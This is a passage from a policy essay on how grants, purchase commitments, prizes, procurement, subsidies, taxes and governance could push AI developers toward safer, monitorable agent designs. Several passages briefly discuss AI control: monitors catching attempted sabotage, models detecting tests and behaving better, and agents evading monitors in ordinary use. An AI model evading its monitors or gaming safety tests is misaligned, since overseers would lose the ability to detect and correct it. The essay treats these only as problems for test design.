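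These plans concern the speed of development and don't prescribe a design, but they could still affect which one developers choose. An agreement on common standards could require readable reasoning, and a slower race would leave more time to try designs that initially perform worse. The evaluators could also reduce honest doubt. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), Anthropic promised them desks, badges, access to its training procedures and the right to publish key findings about risk without its editorial control. If a developer tested an interpretable agent and dropped it, embedded evaluators might be the only outsiders able to learn why. However, Anthropic's promise doesn't clearly cover research it abandoned for commercial reasons.

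Antitrust law is an obstacle to the agreements but not to the evaluators, since each company can admit evaluators on its own. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Joint safety testing would probably pass. A joint pause is riskier because it looks like an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic antitrust violation. A court might see an agreement to sell only a less capable design in much the same way.

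A US law protects joint research by requiring courts to weigh its benefits and by limiting damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for temporary restrictions tied to specific dangers, with a public process for reviewing them. Congress could also create an exemption like the one it passed in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Developers can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan.

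Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. The EU cannot offer an equivalent because it ended individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

Car manufacturers have given antitrust authorities good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In the 1950s, US carmakers agreed to share their research on pollution controls, and in 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay fitting the equipment. The industry had told California that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from four outside suppliers in 1964, the carmakers said they could fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case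 without admitting wrongdoing.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The agreement removed the risk that one company would introduce a cleaner design and force the others to follow.

An agreement among AI developers to use the same monitoring methods could do the same, because none of them would then gain much from building a more interpretable agent. Any such agreement should therefore set a minimum that companies may exceed, and people outside the industry should be able to read it. Independent suppliers are also valuable. In the carmakers' case, their devices showed that the industry's estimate was too pessimistic.

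### Would incumbents write the rules for themselves?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to protect itself from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Anthropic of seeking this, and compares its proposals to an approval process, designed by established drug companies, that is too expensive for any generic drug to pass. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) notes that the large US developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their sales. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

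A company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs. SawStop would have earned royalties from a rule on table-saw brakes that might also have prevented thousands of injuries. It is reasonable to suspect a company of self-interest when it proposes a rule, but it is more useful to ask what the rule would cost that company.

By that measure, Anthropic's record is mixed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from being sued. A company that mainly wanted legal protection would be unlikely to ask for either. But Amodei also wants liability to depend on fault, which would cost Anthropic less than strict liability. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the company's bill would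 apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake.

Size limits can protect small competitors from the cost of compliance. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Future of Life Institute's bill covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A rule that required every agent to produce a chain of thought for inspection would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could exclude an entrant with a safer design that people could understand in some other way. Legislators could avoid this by accepting any method that lets an outside monitor detect misbehaviour equally well.

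### Owners who could accept less profit

Ownership rules can weaken the replacement effect inside a company by giving control to people who do not need the highest profit. Anthropic has two such arrangements. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's shares, elects a majority of the board. According to an October 2026 *Fortune* article, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

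If a safer design cut Anthropic's profit from 1,000 to 960, outside shareholders could complain but could not outvote the founders. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so they would personally lose less. If they refused the design, the trust could elect directors who favoured it. This would be slow, and the trustees would first have to learn of the design.

The non-profit that controls OpenAI has a large financial interest in its profits. Since a reorganization in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the commercial company, in which it then held about 26% of the shares. The foundation pays for its charitable work largely from that stake, so a safer design that halved OpenAI's profits would also shrink the foundation's budget. But as a condition of the reorganization, Delaware's attorney general required directors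 to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

The foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, but it can't order the company to build a safer one. The committee could come close by refusing to approve an opaque model until OpenAI offered a readable version, if its members were willing to let competitors go ahead in the meantime. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's governance removes competition, and Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing limit how much revenue even a determined board could give up.

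No published case shows either body putting a safer design ahead of sales. OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but the reason it gave was a lack of candour. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The company made those choices itself, and Mowshowitz comments that it has done so only some of the time.

A foundation can also use its control to demand more sales. In October 2025, the foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk forced out most of the independent directors after the company fell behind Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The foundation's chair said the board had responded too slowly to changes in the market. The foundation had a charitable purpose and enough votes to accept lower profits, but it used those votes to make the company compete harder.

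Trustees could act more easily if managers had to tell them whenever the company rejected a safer design for commercial reasons. They could then ask how much profit was at stake, and whether managers were responding to a rival or to a forecast of lost sales. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a rule.

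## Public money, purchasing and prizes that change the incentive

Public money can compensate a developer for the profit it loses by adopting a safer design, or it can pay an outsider to build that design. Paying an outsider is often cheaper, because the outsider has no existing sales to lose.

Suppose the developer with 100 customers has not yet built its safer product, and building it would cost 700. Launching would leave the developer with 260 instead of 1,000, so a government would have to pay it more than 740. An entrant would earn 560 from the product's 80 buyers, 140 less than the development cost, so a grant of just over 140 would be enough. The difference of 600 is the profit the developer already earns from the 60 customers who would switch.

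Once those 60 customers have left, protecting the old profit is no longer a reason to wait. If the developer could copy the design and win half of the 80 buyers at the same margin, it would earn an extra 280, so it would copy the entrant if that cost less than 280. An entrant that expected to be copied would need a grant of about 420, still well below 740.

A grant to an entrant avoids the problem of cannibalization, because the entrant has no existing product to undercut, but it doesn't remove competition from other developers. If customers prefer a rival's more capable agent, the entrant will sell little, and the grant will only show whether the design works and what it costs. That knowledge could still be valuable, since so few people have tried to build interpretable models at a large scale.

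### What funders have committed

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is the clearest case of public money for a different design. It started in June 2025 with 15 staff and US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). A later grant took the total above US$35 million, as The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, or roughly US$215 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

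LawZero's main results so far are theoretical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, if Scientist AI also checks its own answers for danger, training is unlikely to produce a version that causes serious harm. To cause such harm, the system would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which nothing in its training would reward. The argument relies on first sorting the training data to separate "someone claimed x" from "x is true". They specify what this sorting must achieve but give no finished method for it, and they do not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. The experiments in LawZero's *Research* include tests on other groups' open models with 8 to 32 billion weights.

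The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, described in its *Funded projects*. Researchers are developing formal languages for describing a system, its safety requirements and a computer-checkable proof that the system meets them. The current aim is for fleets of AI agents to verify critical software and the machinery it controls. This could make agents' work safer whatever their design, so it would not compete with the agents that developers sell.

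The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, funds research into making AI follow human intentions. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports a £27 million fund and a first round of 60 projects in eight countries. That averages £450,000 per project, and The Alignment Project limits grants to £1 million. Such a grant can fund a small team for a few years but not the training of a large model. Researchers can also get up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, DIGIT reports, which would allow more serious experiments. The institute, which mainly tests other organizations' models, is to receive another £120 million under the October 2026 budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

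Private funders have made comparable commitments. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving says its grant to Resolution, a new alignment research group, is its largest ever for AI safety. The base grant is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces money for another research group. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has pledged computing to British safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*.

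| Recipient | Commitment, in millions of US dollars | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, from Canada and Germany | Up to about 215 | Scientist AI |
| British safety researchers | 250, as computing over five years | General safety research |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 budget | 161 | Testing and research |
| Resolution | Up to 160 | Alignment research |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | About 79 | Mathematical verification |
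| Alignment Project | About 36 | 60 smaller projects |
| FAR.AI | More than 30 | Research and workshops |

The commitments in the table total a little under $1 billion. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due before the end of 2030, or nearly $300 million a day. The table's total would cover a little over three days of those payments. Much of Anthropic's computing will serve customers, so this comparison overstates the gap in research, but the gap is still very large.

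### What such budgets can build

A budget of this size can still pay for a useful experiment. At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, about 310 times what Guide Labs used for the main training run of Steerling-8B. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took close to that much computing. By 2025 the largest training runs used more than ten times as much.

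LawZero or a similar group could therefore compare an interpretable design with an ordinary one at several sizes, up to roughly the frontier of 2023. It could not also afford to build an agent that competed with Claude Code, and the comparison would need money for staff and failed attempts. A design like OpenAI's sparse models needs at least 100 times as much computing as an ordinary model, so spending $100 million on it would produce about the same ability as an ordinary model that cost $1 million to train.

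If the experiment succeeded, established developers could no longer claim that the design was unproven at scale. They might still decline to sell it, but would have to give a commercial reason.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Unlike a grant, which pays for work that may fail, an advance market commitment pays only for a product that meets a standard set in advance. It also protects the developer from buyers who, once the company has paid for the research, can push the price down towards the cost of making each unit. A company that expects this may never start the research.

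In 2007, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. A vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, but it was expensive and did not cover strains common in poorer ones.

The funders began by defining the product. A vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the region where it would be used, including three named strains. The World Health Organization checked each vaccine's quality, and an independent committee decided whether it qualified.

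Each manufacturer then agreed to supply a share of a planned 200 million doses a year for ten years, and could earn the same share of the fund. It received $7 for each of its first doses, half of it from the fund, and could charge no more than $3.50 for each dose after that. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the total, could earn $225 million from the fund, enough to top up the price of about 64 million of its 300 million doses. Countries still had to ask for the vaccine, so the company bore some of the risk of low demand.

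GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 with a cheaper vaccine. That year, Michael Kremer, an economist who helped develop the idea, and two colleagues wrote that the programme had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

The vaccines saved those lives, but it is much less clear how many the commitment saved. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines before they signed, and could expect large profits from rich countries. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the price was too high and that most of the subsidy went to two very profitable companies. Supporters reply that the commitment was meant to get manufacturers to build enough capacity for poorer countries. Kremer and his colleagues found that coverage in those countries caught up with the world average about five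 years sooner than it did for a rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Although the two vaccines differed in other ways, this is reasonable evidence that the commitment sped up delivery, but not that it led anyone to invent a vaccine.

### A commitment for controllable AI

Governments already use this method for AI hardware. In November 2025 the UK government promised up to £100 million to buy chips from British companies if the chips met a performance standard. A commitment for safer agents would need more terms.

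| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | Controllable AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Covers the required strains | Completes a set share of realistic tasks |
| Safety | Passes medical trials | A monitor catches a set share of attempted sabotage, with few false alarms |
| Judge | World Health Organization and an independent committee | Testers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays |
| Quantity | 200 million doses a year | A number of tasks or users a year |
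| Extra payment | $3.50 a dose at first | Enough to cover the extra cost of each task |
| Later changes | New approval for important changes | New tests whenever the developer updates the model |

The usefulness term is necessary because an agent that refuses every task is safe but useless. The standard should also let developers choose the design, so that readable reasoning, an interpretable model and a method nobody has thought of yet could all qualify.

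Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task and spends $3 of that on computing. If a more readable model doubled the computing cost, a payment of $3 a task would restore the developer's margin. A commitment of $300 million would cover 100 million tasks, or $1 billion of sales. That market is small compared with Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion, but it could support a start-up.

Safety is the hardest term to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a serious accident less than once in 100,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 300,000 representative tasks without one. Computers can run that many fairly quickly, but making them representative is harder, because the worst failures may happen in situations that testers did not imagine.

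A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which bacteria in a drug trial do not do. Payment makes this worse because a developer that stood to earn $300 million would train its models on anything resembling the test, which might teach them to pass without making them safer.

Testers could reduce these problems by keeping the tasks secret, and by training some copies of the agent to attempt sabotage and checking whether the monitor caught them. The fund could also withhold half of each payment for two years, and cancel that half if investigators found that the agent had evaded its monitor in ordinary use. A company would then earn less from a design that passed the tests but evaded its monitor in use, though start-ups might struggle to wait for the money.

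A purchase commitment probably suits readable reasoning better than a new design. The pneumococcal programme rewarded companies that were already close to having a suitable vaccine. An interpretable agent is much further away, and few investors would finance years of research for a payment that depends on a test nobody has written yet, so grants would have to come first.

### Prizes

A prize also pays for results, but often for a demonstration rather than continued sales. This is a weakness if the aim is to change what companies sell, because a developer could win the prize with a safer agent and then never sell it.

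In the early 1990s, 24 American electricity companies offered $30 million to the manufacturer with the best design for an efficient refrigerator that did not use ozone-damaging chemicals. They paid the winner, Whirlpool, for each refrigerator it sold in their areas, so it could not earn the money with a prototype. The prize got an established company to make a better product, but fewer customers bought it than planned, so Whirlpool did not collect the full amount.

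The electricity companies could measure a refrigerator's power use in a laboratory. A prize for an AI component could work the same way if the component had a narrow job, such as detecting sabotage in a fixed set of recorded agent runs. Rules for a prize for a controllable agent would be harder to write, because the judges would face the same problems as the testers for an advance market commitment.

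### Governments as the first customers

A new product is often too expensive or too limited for most buyers. A government that wants the product can buy early versions and keep its maker in business while the product improves. Unlike a private customer, a government is also responsible for people who would be harmed by an AI agent they never bought, which gives it another reason to buy safer designs.

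Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip, are the best-known success of public purchasing. The US military and the space programme needed light, reliable electronics for missiles and spacecraft, and would pay for them. According to the economist John Tilton, the government bought all US production in 1962, when a circuit cost $50 on average. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33, and companies had started to buy circuits too, which reduced the government's share to 37%.

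Purchasing also helped newer companies more than research contracts did, because the military cared more about whether parts worked than about how long a supplier's record was. According to Tilton, established electronics companies received more than three-quarters of federal research money for semiconductors in 1959, while newer firms won about two-thirds of military sales.

Integrated circuits soon became better than the old components in almost every way, but a safer AI agent might never surpass less safe ones like that. Driver's airbags are a closer comparison because they were a safety feature that carmakers had resisted for years. In the mid-1980s, the US government bought about 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags, and Ford then offered the airbags to the public. But a 1984 federal rule was about to require automatic crash protection, so the purchase was probably only part of the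 reason.

A government could create a similar first market for AI by refusing to buy agents whose reasoning a monitor cannot check, at least for sensitive work. It could also give safer designs a price advantage when comparing bids. US agencies already do this for American goods by adding at least 20% to the price of most foreign bids. If they added 20% to bids for AI agents that missed a safety standard, a $10 million bid would count as $12 million and lose to an $11.5 million bid for a safer agent.

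Current purchasing rules give developers little incentive to adopt safer designs. US government guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to protect their data, avoid depending on a single supplier and test AI before using it for important decisions. Guidance from December 2025 adds requirements on the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. Neither document favors designs that people can understand or monitor more easily. In the EU, template contract terms for public buyers cover transparency and human oversight, but using them is voluntary.

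Britain now has a purchasing scheme that could be adapted to reward safer AI designs. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announces the first two contracts from a £180 million programme that makes the government an early customer for small AI companies. The programme aims to strengthen national security, improve public services and promote economic growth, and it does not require safer designs. Both contracts could still help such designs. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems around them, which would make it easier to try a new company's model. Doubleword will receive £2 million and aims to halve the cost of running models, which would make designs that need more computing less expensive.

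### Subsidies

The developer with 100 customers earns 1,000 if it holds back its finished safer product and 960 if it launches it. Launching earns 40 less and the safer product has 80 users, so a subsidy of more than 0.5 per user makes launching more profitable.

The subsidy has to rise as the safer product becomes less capable. If the margin on it fell from 7 to 5 and the same people bought it, the shortfall would be 200 and the subsidy would be 2.5 per buyer. In practice, fewer people would buy it too. The table shows three possible cases, assuming as before that each customer who leaves the old agent prevents 1 in harm to outsiders.

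| Capability gap | Margin on safer product | Customers who switch | New customers | Shortfall | Subsidy per user | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Medium | 6 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 2.0 | 40 |
| Large | 4 | 20 | 2 | 112 | 5.1 | 20 |

The government spends 40 to prevent 60 in harm when the gap is small, and 112 to prevent 20 when it is large. Subsidies are therefore most useful for designs that are nearly competitive. For the rest, the government would do better to spend the money on research that narrows the gap, unless the harm from the old agent was much greater than 1.

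### Taxes on the riskier product

A tax on the old agent changes the developer's profit just as liability does, so launching becomes the better choice once the tax exceeds about 0.67 per user. But a government can collect a tax before anyone is hurt and without proving who caused the harm.

A government could also use the tax to pay for the subsidy. If it charged 0.4 for each user of the old agent and paid 0.2 for each user of the safer one, the developer would earn 960 whether or not it launched the safer agent, so slightly higher rates would make it launch. At 0.4 and 0.2, the tax on the 40 remaining users of the old agent would raise 16, exactly enough to pay the subsidy for the 80 users of the safer one.

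A tax also works better when sellers compete, because if it applies to all of them, customers cannot avoid it by switching to a competitor with the same kind of agent. But the tax must be high enough to outweigh the value customers place on the extra capability, and they may find a seller abroad who does not pay it.

The government would also have to decide what to tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, recommend matching a tax to a particular harm and choosing something officials can measure. Electricity is easy to measure, and Virginia has approved a tax on its use by data centres. But a tax on electricity or computing could put safer designs at a disadvantage. If an ordinary agent uses $3 of computing for a task and a more readable one uses $6, a 10% tax adds 30 cents to the first and 60 cents to the second. The tax would also reward opaque designs that use less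 computing.

The tax would have to depend on how safe an agent was, so it would need the same kind of test as an advance market commitment. Until such a test exists, officials could tax a simpler feature, such as opaque reasoning above a set depth. Faivre and Cen note that a tax has a practical advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass many tax measures by a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

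### How the money could be wasted

Governments may fund the wrong design. Scientist AI might be inaccurate, or too slow to check an agent's actions in time. Governments could limit their losses by releasing money in stages, as Coefficient Giving is doing with part of Resolution's grant. They could require results at each model size, which would let them stop before the most expensive stage. They could also support several designs, although dividing $100 million among 60 teams would leave none able to test a large model. Advance market commitments and taxes reduce the risk of choosing the wrong design because officials set a standard and leave the design to companies, but a bad standard would be just as wasteful.

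A developer might also hire the people whom the public has paid to train, or buy their organization. In 2005 a team from Stanford University won a $2 million US government prize for a driverless car, and its leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started Google's driverless-car project. That probably helped the technology, since Google had the money to develop it and sold no cars that it could undercut. Hiring might not help if an AI developer recruited a team whose design threatened its own agents. LawZero's non-profit structure makes it hard to buy, but a developer could still hire its researchers.

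Funders can limit the damage by requiring teams to publish their methods, or to license them to others if work stops. The British purchasing programme lets companies keep the intellectual property they create, which helps them attract investors but means a later buyer could acquire it. Since 1980, US law has allowed agencies to license some federally funded inventions to others if the owner does not put them to use. No agency used this power in its first 40 years, so a condition that takes effect automatically would be more convincing.

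A government may pay for work that companies would have done anyway. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, as announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, so developers evidently pay for some outside safety research without a subsidy. A subsidy for every agent with readable reasoning would mostly go to companies that already sell such agents.

Evidence from energy research suggests that small, early grants avoid this problem better than larger, later ones. The economist Sabrina Howell compared companies that narrowly won US Department of Energy grants with companies that narrowly missed them. A first grant of about $150,000 nearly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, while a second grant of about $1 million had little effect. The first grant seems to have helped by paying for a prototype that reduced investors' doubts.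 A convincing test of a new AI design costs much more than $150,000, but the same reasoning supports funding the first large experiment rather than subsidizing a company that could already attract investors.

The government could pay established developers only for improvement. If monitors already catch 80% of attempted sabotage by the agents on sale, it could subsidize agents whose attempts are caught 95% of the time, and raise that requirement as other agents improve.
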